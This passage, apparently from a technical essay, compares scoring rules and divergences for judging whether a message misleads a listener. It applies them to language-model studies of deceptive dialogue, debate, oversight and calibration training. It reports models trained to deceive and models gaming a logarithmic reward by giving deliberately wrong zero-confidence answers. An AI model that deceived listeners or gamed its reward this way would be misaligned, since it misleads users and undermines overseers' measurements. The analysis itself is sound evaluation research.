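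Someone who wants to keep the logarithms can average the two directions of KL. In the mechanic's case, the average is 0.62 before either message, 0.66 after A and 0.55 after B, so only A misleads. But the average is infinite whenever either direction is, and *Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (2007) points out that such symmetrized divergences are not generally Bregman divergences.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* solves the problem of infinite values by comparing both sets of credences with their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

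$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q,m).$$

The midpoint gives some credence to every option that either person considers possible, so neither term can be infinite. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) notes that the total never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, even if the two distributions have no options in common. If a fair coin decides whether we draw an option using $p$ or $q$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information that the drawn option gives about how the coin landed. It measures how easily we could tell the two sets of credences apart, without treating either as the standard.

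This measure often gives sensible results. For the customer, it is 0.11 before the message, 0.14 after A and 0.07 after B. The benchmark-first KL also rises after A and falls after B. If the benchmark is certainty of the truth, this measure depends only on the listener's credence in the true option, so it always agrees with the logarithmic rule about whether a message misleads.

But it loses the connection to a proper score. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) prove in *Information Measures* that, among *f-divergences*, which are built from the ratios between two sets of probabilities, only KL divergence is also a Bregman divergence. Jensen-Shannon is an f-divergence, and so is the listener-first KL when we read it as a distance from the benchmark. Since neither is a multiple of the benchmark-first KL, neither is a Bregman divergence, and no strictly proper scoring rule produces either of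 them.

A measure that isn't a Bregman divergence can still give correct verdicts. The square of the KL divergence is not a Bregman divergence (*On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction*, 2026), but squaring never changes which of two listeners is closer to the benchmark. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which isn't Bregman either, can give wrong verdicts when an evaluator compares listeners with outcomes instead of with a speaker's credences. Suppose a listener has a credence of 0.7 in an event that has a 70% chance of happening. The listener's average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the outcome is 0.185. If a message makes the listener overconfident, with a credence of 0.82, the average drops to 0.179. An evaluator who used this average would count the message as an improvement, although it moved the listener away from the correct probability.

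Jensen-Shannon divergence is more useful when there is no benchmark. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses it to find the reasoning steps at which a language model's expected answer shifts most. The method interrupts the model between steps, prompts it for a final answer, and reads the probabilities of the 20 most likely first words or word fragments of that answer. If a candidate drops off this list, KL divergence can become infinite, and one unimportant candidate could then determine which step gets the highest value. Jensen-Shannon stays bounded and gives the same value for a shift and its reversal. This suits the researchers' purpose, because they are looking for changes in the model's answer and have no correct answer to compare it with at that stage.

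## Credences near zero and unlimited penalties

KL divergence can be infinite because the logarithmic rule has no worst possible score. On a partition, Brier inaccuracy never exceeds 2 and spherical inaccuracy never exceeds 1, but logarithmic inaccuracy grows without limit as the credence in the truth approaches zero. This growth affects comparisons between messages well before any credence reaches zero.

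### Two small probabilities

Take two listeners, each of whom is considering two options. One message lowers the first listener's credence in the truth from 0.5 to 0.1, and another lowers the second listener's from 0.001 to 0.00001. Both messages mislead on every strictly proper rule, but the rules disagree about which is worse:

| Credence in the truth | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
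| 0.5 to 0.1 | +1.12 | +1.61 | +0.597 |
| 0.001 to 0.00001 | +0.0040 | +4.61 | +0.0010 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the second message is nearly three times as bad as the first. Under the Brier rule, the first is about 280 times as bad as the second, and under the spherical rule it is about 600 times as bad.

The logarithmic rule compares credences by their ratio. The first listener's credence in the truth fell by a factor of 5 and the second's by a factor of 100. Near zero, the other two rules depend almost entirely on the difference between credences, and the second listener's credence fell by only a tenth of a percentage point.

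As with Alice's umbrella, each threshold can stand for a choice about whether to take a precaution. For a threshold $t$ close to zero, the logarithmic weights describe a precaution that costs about 1 and prevents a loss of about $1/t$, while the Brier weights describe one that costs about $4t$ and prevents a loss of about 4. So on the logarithmic rule, the second listener has stopped guarding against disasters up to 100,000 times as costly as the precaution, whereas on the Brier rule, the same listener has only skipped some precautions that cost very little and prevent a moderate loss.

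The logarithmic ranking makes sense if rarer dangers tend to be worse. A Brier average can hide mistakes about these rare, serious dangers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Brier scores give too much weight to questions about common events (those with a high base rate).

### One listener at zero

These differences in size can change the verdict when an evaluator averages over several listeners. Suppose ten people start with a credence of 0.5 in the truth. A message moves nine of them to 0.9 and the tenth to nearly zero. The average change in inaccuracy depends on how near:

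| Tenth listener's final credence | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | −0.28 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 | −0.28 | +0.09 |
| 0.000001 | −0.28 | +0.78 |
| 0 | −0.28 | infinite |

If the listeners report their credences in whole percentages, the tenth reports 0% in all four cases. Taken literally, that answer makes the average logarithmic penalty infinite, even if the message helped a million other people. But the listener may have rounded down from 0.4%, in which case the message made the group slightly more accurate on average.

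Rounding can also make a message look infinitely helpful. A listener whose credence in the truth rises from 0.4% to 0.6% reports 0% and then 1%, so the recorded inaccuracy falls from infinity to 4.6. If the listener reports 0% both times, the change is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

When the benchmark is uncertain and a listener reports a credence of zero, the choice of divergence can determine whether the message counts as misleading. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.001 that a drug will harm a patient's liver, and the patient's credence is 0.2. The doctor says "It won't hurt your liver," and the patient then reports a credence of 0. The Brier divergence from the doctor's credences falls from 0.079 to almost zero, but the benchmark-first KL divergence rises from 0.22 to infinity.

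If the patient's credence is really 0.0001, the KL falls to 0.0014, and the message counts as a large improvement. It counts as an improvement unless the patient's credence drops below about $10^{-97}$. So under KL, the doctor misled the patient only if we take "0%" literally.

### The case for an unlimited penalty

An infinite penalty has a rationale if the credence in the truth really is zero. Conditionalization multiplies a credence by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a credence of zero stays at zero. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in the truth can get back to 0.5 with evidence that is nine times as likely if the truth holds as if it doesn't. Starting from 0.00001, they would need evidence about 100,000 times as likely. If a message drives the credence to zero, no later message can repair the damage.

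McCutcheon also argues that people who give the truth no credence should be willing to bet against it at any odds. They would go on losing such bets without limit, perhaps concluding that they were hallucinating their debts. McCutcheon notes that the penalty grows slowly as credence in the truth approaches zero. A credence of one in a trillion has an inaccuracy of only about 40 bits, about 40 times that of a credence of 1/2.

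Both arguments assume an idealized listener. People who call something impossible often change their minds when they see it happen, which suggests that their credence was never exactly zero or that they don't always conditionalize. The infinite penalty is right for a listener whose credence can never rise above zero, but a survey answer of "0%" is poor evidence that someone is such a listener.

### Selten's objection

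*Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (Selten, 1998) shows that the Brier rule, apart from its scale, is the only rule that meets four requirements for comparing theories that assign probabilities to experimental results. One requirement is that the divergence must be symmetric. KL violates this, most severely at zero. Under KL, a theory that calls an event impossible when its chance is 0.001 has an infinite expected loss, while a theory that gives an impossible event a probability of 0.001 has an expected loss of 0.001.

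Selten complains that the logarithmic rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call something extremely improbable impossible. He also objects to how the rule treats small nonzero probabilities. He calls a rule *hypersensitive* if two distributions without zeros can be arbitrarily close while the expected loss from using one in place of the other is arbitrarily large.

Suppose an event has a chance of 0.001 and a theory gives it a probability of $10^{-10000}$. The two probabilities differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the theory's expected logarithmic loss is 23. Selten worries that, in practice, scientists seldom have a good reason to write $10^{-5}$ rather than $10^{-10}$, yet the choice can decide which theory scores better.

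McCutcheon answers that this rarely matters when only a few options are improbable. Suppose a tossed coin has a chance of $10^{-5}$ of landing neither heads nor tails. Assigning that outcome a probability of $10^{-10}$ raises the average loss by only about 0.0001, and even $10^{-50}$ raises it by only about 0.001, because the large penalty so rarely applies. The average loss becomes large only for probabilities far smaller than these.

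In other cases, every option is improbable. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors has $2^{63}$ possible sets of results, and even the most likely might have a probability of only $2^{-30}$. McCutcheon replies that forecasters can still give sensible probabilities by estimating the probability of each match result and multiplying.

This answer works if we average over many tosses, but not if we judge one message after the coin has landed on its edge. A message that lowered someone's credence in that outcome from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-10}$ then has a misleadingness of 11.5, even though hardly anyone could state their credence precisely enough to confirm such a change.

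Errors in recording the correct answer cause a similar problem. Suppose a message raises a listener's credence in the truth from 0.99 to 0.999999, but the evaluator records the wrong answer one time in a hundred. Over many such cases, the average logarithmic inaccuracy rises from 0.056 to 0.138, so the message seems misleading. The average Brier inaccuracy also rises, but only from 0.0198 to 0.0200.

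### Putting a floor under the score

The usual fix is to treat any credence below some small number as equal to that number. The idea is old. McCutcheon recounts that Shuford, Albert and Massengill asked in 1966 how anyone could give a student a score of minus infinity. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) restricts probabilities to the range from $10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-6}$ before applying the logarithmic rule, because AI agents' confidence reports can cluster at the extremes.

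A floor on the score can change whether a message counts as misleading. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one language model forecasts how a text will continue, and a second model, the scorer, assigns probabilities to the words or word fragments of the real continuation. The forecast is in effect a message to the scorer. The benchmark's main score counts any word or fragment's natural log probability below −2 as −2, so it treats all probabilities below about 0.135 alike.

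Without that floor, forecasts by the small model GPT-5.4 nano make the true continuation less likely than a control with the same context budget does. According to the paper, this happens because a forecast sometimes makes the scorer confident about a fragment that turns out to be badly wrong, and that single fragment dominates the average.

The drawback is that a floored logarithmic score is no longer proper. Ye and colleagues prove this with a floor of 0.001. Take two options and a person whose credences are $(1-\delta, \delta)$, where $\delta$ is below the floor. If they report these credences honestly, their expected inaccuracy is

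$$-(1-\delta)\ln(1-\delta) - \delta \ln 0.001.$$

If they instead report certainty in the first option, their expected inaccuracy is

$$-\delta \ln 0.001.$$

The second term is the same in both cases because the floor applies to both reports. Reporting honestly therefore adds $-(1-\delta)\ln(1-\delta)$ to the expected penalty, which is always positive. The same calculation shows that people do better by reporting zero even if their credence is above the floor, up to about 0.0027.

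The gain from exaggerating is tiny with two options but can be large with many. Suppose a speaker has a credence of 0.75 in one option and 0.0005 in each of 500 others. The speaker expects a floored inaccuracy of 1.94 from these credences but only 1.73 from certainty in the first option. A message that moved a listener from the speaker's credences to that certainty would therefore count as an improvement.

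The problem arises because the floor raises small credences without lowering large ones, so the scored credences can add up to more than 1. With two options, the evaluator can avoid this by clipping at both ends, for example by raising credences below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowering those above 0.999 to 0.999. An honest report then does at least as well as any other, but the rule is still not strictly proper, because all reports below 0.001 get the same score.

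Once a listener's credence in the truth is at or below the floor, misleading them further adds no penalty. With a floor of 0.001, a message that lowers that credence from 0.001 to 0.00001 has a misleadingness of zero, as does one that makes the listener certain of a falsehood.

The choice of floor can also determine whether an average change is positive or negative. If the tenth listener in the earlier group ends up at exactly zero, the average change is −0.14 with a floor of 0.01, so the message counts as helpful, but +0.09 with a floor of 0.001, so it counts as misleading. An evaluator should therefore fix both the floor and the scoring rule in advance, and check whether a different floor would change the verdict.

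The mathematical-text benchmark also includes milder fixes, such as taking the square root of each logarithmic loss. These always assign different losses to different credences, but they aren't strictly proper either. Shuford and colleagues proved that, with three or more options, the logarithmic rule and its multiples are the only proper rules that depend smoothly on the credence in the true option alone. McCutcheon shows that the result holds without the smoothness condition.

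For two options, changing the threshold weights works better. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* uses a family of rules with weights

$$G''(t) = t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 gives the Brier rule, apart from its scale, and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic rule. Any positive values give a strictly proper rule with a finite maximum penalty. If both are 0.1, the maximum is about 9.9. A fall in credence from 0.5 to 0.1 then raises the penalty by 1.35, and a fall from 0.001 to 0.00001 raises it by 1.85, so the second is still worse under this rule. Every further fall raises the penalty, but one listener with a credence of zero can't make the average penalty infinite.

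### Adding a score to a reward for correct answers

Unlimited penalties can also have side effects when developers use a score to train a language model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore have the model state its confidence $q$ that its answer is correct, and subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. The reward is

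$$1-(1-q)^2 \;\text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad -q^2 \;\text{ if it is wrong}.$$

Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right. Since the Brier rule is strictly proper, the best confidence to state is $q = p$, and the expected reward is then

$$p\left[1-(1-p)^2\right] - (1-p)p^2 = p^2.$$

This always rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward is instead

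$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which first falls and then rises:

| Chance of being right | With Brier penalty | With logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, an answer that is almost certainly wrong scores higher than one with an even chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, calculate that this beats an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 0.648.

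To see why, suppose the model gives an answer with a stated confidence of 1%. The logarithmic penalty is 0.01 if the answer is wrong but 4.61 if it is right, and the bonus of 1 for a correct answer doesn't make up the difference. Damani and colleagues state the general condition. If a correct answer earns a bonus of $\lambda$, and $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ are the penalties for stating confidence $p$ in an answer that proves right or wrong, better answers always earn at least as much if and only if

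$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p.$$

For the Brier rule, the left side is $1-2p$, so a bonus of 1 is enough, as it is for the spherical rule. For the logarithmic rule, the left side is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also interprets the Brier result in terms of decisions. It considers a system that passes on the model's answer only if the stated confidence reaches a target $t$. An answer passed on scores $1-t$ if it is right and $-t$ if it is wrong, and a withheld answer scores 0. The paper shows that the Brier-based reward is exactly twice the average of this score over all targets from 0 to 1. If the model honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is $p - t$ at each target below $p$ and 0 at higher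 targets, so a more reliable answer never has a lower expected score at any target.

Damani and colleagues compared the Brier and logarithmic penalties with a guessing game. They showed a model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw. The model could also answer "−1", which was always wrong, and report zero confidence. After training with the Brier penalty, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. With the logarithmic penalty, it answered "−1" nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

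A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero is useless, but it doesn't mislead a user who believes that confidence, because the confidence is perfectly accurate. So the game shows that the logarithmic penalty can reward unhelpful answers, but not that the logarithmic rule measures accuracy badly.

The collapse did not happen in every task. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, Damani and colleagues found an accuracy of 62.1% with the Brier penalty and 59.5% with the logarithmic one. Tan and colleagues later found much larger losses on other questions. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing and on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. These are some of the accuracies:

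| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| With logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| With logarithmic penalty times 0.19 | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

On HotpotQA, the logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy proportionally more on the hard questions, as expected in theory for a model that gives up when it is unlikely to be right. The weaker logarithmic penalty in the last row satisfies Damani and colleagues' condition as long as the chance of being right is above 1 in 203. Setting a floor on the stated confidence at that level would remove the remaining incentive to answer wrongly, because it limits the penalty for a correct answer given with low confidence.

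A finite penalty is neither sufficient nor necessary to remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Doubling the Brier penalty keeps it finite, but a deliberate error then earns more than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 1/2. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, this reward also reduced accuracy on DeepMath to almost zero. They construct another reward, equal to $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, which has an unlimited penalty for confident errors but doesn't create this incentive. Accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions was still only 33.1% with this reward, so removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that training will preserve accuracy.

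## What the choice changes in tests and training of language models

Researchers have mostly used proper scores to grade what a language model says about its own answers. To find out whether the model misleads anyone, they also need the listener's beliefs before and after it speaks. Researchers who collect these beliefs have graded them with absolute distances, average credences, counts of right answers or proper scores, and the choice can change whether a conversation counts as misleading.

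### Belief misalignment

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called *belief misalignment*. Two language models talk to each other. The speaker knows certain facts and has a goal, and the listener is not told to be suspicious. The paper uses four tasks. A seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house, a nutritionist advises a patient about energy levels, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players bargain over books, hats and balls, neither knowing what the items are worth to the other. The first three tasks each involve five facts, such as whether the house has a garage.

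A separate language model reads the conversation and estimates what the listener believes about each fact. Write $\phi_i$ for the truth value of fact $i$ (1 or 0), $b_i$ for the listener's credence in it, and $n$ for the number of times the speaker talks. Belief misalignment is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i |\phi_i - b_i^{\text{after}}| - \sum_i |\phi_i - b_i^{\text{before}}|\right).$$

Apart from the division by $n$, this is the measure $M$ with the truth as the benchmark and absolute distance in place of a divergence. A positive value means the conversation left the listener further from the truth. Dividing by $n$ changes the size of the value but not its sign. Two new false beliefs add 0.4 if the speaker talks five times and 0.2 if it talks ten times, so a speaker could shrink its score by adding harmless remarks.

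Because the formula uses beliefs rather than sentences, it can detect harm done by omission. Abdulhai and colleagues illustrate this with a charity worker who never lies but talks constantly about a planned community kitchen and never mentions that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children. This conversation scores 0 on a count of deceptive statements and 0.25 on belief misalignment.

The score in the example is positive because of two beliefs that a human donor would be unlikely to form from this conversation. The donor is wrong about two facts at the start and four at the end. The false belief that the charity has already helped 100 children was there from the start. The two new errors are that the charity has high administrative costs, which the worker never suggested, and that it isn't planning a kitchen, even though the worker describes the planned kitchen throughout.

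Simulated readers can also misrepresent people's beliefs in other ways, and no scoring rule can correct for that. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which measures what people learn from science news, found that a model simply told to answer as a reader was far too accurate and never said it didn't know. Adding an "I don't know" option and having the model express its uncertainty brought its answers much closer to people's. Even then, the paper recommends the simulation for comparing articles, not for replacing human readers.

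### Two facts about a house

For a single fact, absolute distance equals 1 minus the credence in the right answer. This is the improper rule that rewards overconfidence. A speaker with a credence of 0.7 who moves a listener from 0.7 to 1 therefore expects absolute distance to fall by 0.12. Under the Brier rule, the same speaker expects the listener's inaccuracy to rise by 0.18, and under the logarithmic rule the expected inaccuracy becomes infinite.

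This problem doesn't arise in the house, nutrition and charity tasks, because the speaker knows the facts. If the truth is the benchmark and only one fact is scored, absolute distance agrees with every strictly proper rule, since it rises exactly when the credence in the truth falls. Disagreements appear when an evaluator adds up the scores for several facts.

Suppose a house has a garage and a basement that floods. The seller tells a buyer, "There's a garage, and the basement stays dry." The buyer's credence that there is a garage rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the credence that the basement floods falls from 0.3 to 0.05. Another buyer hears the same message but was less worried about flooding to begin with, so that credence falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Adding the scores for the two facts gives these changes:

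| Credences in the two truths | Absolute distance | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.3 to 0.05 | −0.15 | +0.35 | +1.20 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.1 to 0.01 | −0.31 | −0.14 | +1.71 | −0.19 |

Measured by absolute distance, the seller has helped the worried buyer, who gained 40 percentage points of credence in one truth and lost 25 in the other. But the message is misleading under all three proper rules. The Brier penalty grows with the square of the error, so losing 25 points near the bottom of the scale adds 0.83 to the penalty, while gaining 40 points near the top subtracts only 0.48.

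With the less worried buyer, the message counts as misleading only under the logarithmic rule. The credence in flooding fell by just 9 points, which is outweighed under the other measures by what the buyer learned about the garage. But the logarithmic rule depends on ratios, and the credence in flooding fell by a factor of ten, while the credence in the garage rose by a factor of less than two.

The second verdict also depends on scoring the facts one at a time. An evaluator could instead score the four combinations of garage and flooding together as a single partition. If the buyer considers the two facts independent, the credence in the correct combination falls from 0.05 to 0.009. Brier inaccuracy then rises from 1.31 to 1.79, spherical inaccuracy rises from 0.92 to 0.99, and absolute distance also rises, so the message now misleads the less worried buyer on every measure. Anyone who reports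 belief misalignment for several facts therefore chooses both a distance and whether to apply it to each fact or to their combinations, and either choice can reverse the result.

### What human ratings can settle

Abdulhai and colleagues defend their measure by comparing it with human judgment. They asked 20 annotators to rate how deceptive 60 conversations were, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the correlations with the ratings:

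| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| How far beliefs moved, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Share of utterances a model judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of utterances a model judged false | 0.609 |
| Model's rating of deceptiveness | 0.584 |

This is decent evidence that people care how a conversation affects the listener, but weaker evidence for preferring belief misalignment to mere movement in belief. With 60 conversations, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so the lead of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

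The ratings are even less useful for comparing absolute distance with the proper scoring rules. In the published examples, the model that estimates the listener's beliefs outputs only 0 or 1 for each fact. A false belief adds 1 to the absolute distance, 2 to the Brier score and 1 to the spherical score, and a true belief adds nothing to any of them. All three are therefore proportional to the number of false beliefs, so on data like these they would have exactly the same correlation with the annotators' ratings. The logarithmic score would be infinite for any listener with even one false belief. With outputs of only 0 or 1, neither buyer's change of mind about the garage would appear as a move from 0.5 to 0.9.

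A correlation also doesn't show which scores are above zero. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged, but can move every helpful conversation above zero, where it counts as misleading. This matters because Abdulhai and colleagues rescale their results to run from 0 to 1. In the house task, the raw scores mostly lie between −1 and 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a conversation that leaves the buyer exactly as accurate as before scores about 0.67. The eight models' average scores in that task run from 0.20 to 0.67, so under that assumption most of them left the buyer better informed, and none clearly left the buyer worse informed.

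The effects of different instructions are another reason for caution. In the house task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.68 by default, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training counteracts the instruction to lie and that the model overcompensates when told to be honest, for example by adding needless caveats. That may be right, but an unreliable estimate of the buyer's beliefs could produce the same pattern.

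The other models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2, a Mistral model and three more versions of Llama 3.1. All date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

To choose between the measures, researchers would need conversations on which the measures disagree, like the seller's message, and listeners who report their degrees of belief. They would also have to decide what to ask, because annotators who rate deceptiveness may be responding to the speaker's apparent intentions, while all these measures concern the accuracy of the listener's beliefs.

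### Training a model to mislead less

Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a training signal, penalizing it in the reward when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 9,700 pairs of dialogues from the house task. The best version had a misalignment score of 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-tuned model's 0.49. Its task score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

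When the speaker knows all the facts, the choice of distance doesn't change the ideal behavior, because a listener who becomes certain of every truth gets the best possible score on absolute distance and on all three proper rules. The choice matters when another part of the reward favors misleading the listener, such as a bonus for getting the buyer to visit. A seller trained on absolute distance could then offset the penalty for a lie about the basement by convincing the buyer of a truth about the garage. The Brier rule would prevent that trade with the worried buyer but allow it with the other buyer.

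If the speaker is uncertain, absolute distance rewards making the listener overconfident even without a competing goal.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by rewarding a model with a proper score of its reader's forecasts. The model, Llama 2 7B, writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader then uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. After training, the model began some sentences with phrases such as "I estimate with 75% confidence".

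This reward doesn't use the reader's prior. Subtracting the reader's inaccuracy before reading the paragraph would not change which paragraph gets the highest reward, because that inaccuracy is the same whatever the model writes. But without the prior, nobody can tell whether a given paragraph misled its reader. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, which suits a test of the text but removes the prior that $M$ requires.

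Human readers are too slow for training, so a small language model replaces them. It lists possible answers and gives each a probability, but these probabilities need not add up to 1. The simple logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so the model being trained could score higher by writing text that makes the small model overconfident in every answer at once. Band and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ times the gap between the total and 1.

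If $\lambda$ is at least 1, the reader can't raise the reward by inflating probabilities that add up to 1. Multiplying them all by some $c$ above 1 adds $\ln c$ to the reward and subtracts $\lambda(c-1)$, which is larger because $\ln c$ is always less than $c-1$. Band and colleagues set $\lambda$ above 1 and prove that the reward is then strictly proper.

The researchers trained the model with the logarithmic rule but evaluated it with *expected calibration error*, because readers sometimes give the correct answer a probability of zero, which makes the logarithmic penalty infinite. To calculate expected calibration error, they group forecasts by confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its forecasts that were right. Human and simulated readers had a much lower calibration error with the trained model's text than with text from a version trained only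 to be factual, and their answers were about as accurate or better.

Band and colleagues recognize that calibration error is not a proper score. A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence gets a perfect result, even though that confidence is useless for distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The researchers therefore also checked that the stated confidence varied widely and matched the results at each level.

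### Counting right answers

Studies of human readers often collect confidence ratings but report a simpler measure, such as the share of right answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read an exchange of arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. When two copies of the model argued for opposite sides, the share of right answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one side, chosen without regard to the truth, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

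On a question with two options, counting right answers amounts to using a scoring rule that puts all its weight on the threshold at 1/2. A reader whose credence in the truth rises from 0.45 to 0.55 counts as a complete success, while a fall from 0.45 to 0.05 doesn't change the score. Suppose 100 readers start with a credence of 0.45 in the truth, and a debate moves 60 of them to 0.55 and the other 40 to 0.05. The share of right answers rises from 0% to 60%, but average inaccuracy also rises under the Brier rule, from 0.61 to 0.97, and under the logarithmic and spherical rules.

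Something like this may happen in practice. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) separately examined people who judged a claim about COVID-19 wrongly both before and after hearing from an AI. Among those with mainstream views, confidence in the wrong answer rose by 20.0% after hearing from a single adviser and by 9.9% after a debate. If we read their confidence as a credence, they became less accurate under every strictly proper rule, but their answers count as unchanged.

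Averaging the credences is better, but it measures inaccuracy by absolute distance again. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), the average probability that participants gave to the correct answer rose from 0.52 to 0.75 after they talked with a language model. Only the individual credences can show how Brier or logarithmic inaccuracy changed. If every participant had moved from 0.52 to 0.75, average Brier inaccuracy would have fallen from 0.46 to 0.13. If three quarters had instead become certain of the truth and one quarter certain of the falsehood, the average probability would still have been 0.75, but average Brier inaccuracy would have risen to 0.50 and average logarithmic inaccuracy would have been infinite.

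Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to evaluating a method of supervision by the judge's accuracy. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed whatever it said would look very accurate while providing no supervision. They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If the judge gives the AI's answer credence $p$ when it is true and $q$ when it is false, the measure is $\ln p - \ln q$.

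In their experiments, they replace the logarithms with Brier scores to avoid infinite values:

$$-\left[(p-1)^2+q^2\right]+\left[p^2+(q-1)^2\right].$$

The squares cancel, leaving $2(p-q)$, twice the difference between the credences. This can rank two methods of supervision in the opposite order from the logarithmic version. Suppose that under one method the judge believes a truthful AI with credence 0.8 and a lying one with 0.6, and that under another the credences are 0.10 and 0.05. The logarithmic version gives 0.29 for the first method and 0.69 for the second, so it favors the method under which the judge hardly believes either AI. Twice the difference gives 0.40 and 0.10, so it favors the first.

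Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used this second version in an experiment on 100 mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and debate did better than the alternatives. This result is based on the difference between credences, and the logarithmic ranking could be different.

### One model trained with five scores

All strictly proper rules reward honest forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether it still matters which of them is used to train a model. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, a model with publicly available weights, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. The model saw only articles from before a cutoff date and gave a probability, and its reward was the score of that probability once the outcome was known. They did this with five different scores and tested each resulting model on 965 other questions.

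Besides the three standard rules, they used two from the family whose threshold weights depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Beta(2,8), with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 8$, puts most weight on low thresholds, with a peak at 1/8, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it around 1/2. Lower figures are better throughout this table, which scores only the probability of "yes", so the Brier figures are half as large as they would be with both options:

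| Score used in training | Brier | Logarithmic | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 |

All five trained models improved on the original model, but only two, those trained with the Brier and logarithmic rules, came first on the score they were trained with. On their own scores, the models trained with the spherical rule and Beta(2,8) each came third, and the one trained with Beta(8,8) came last of the five.

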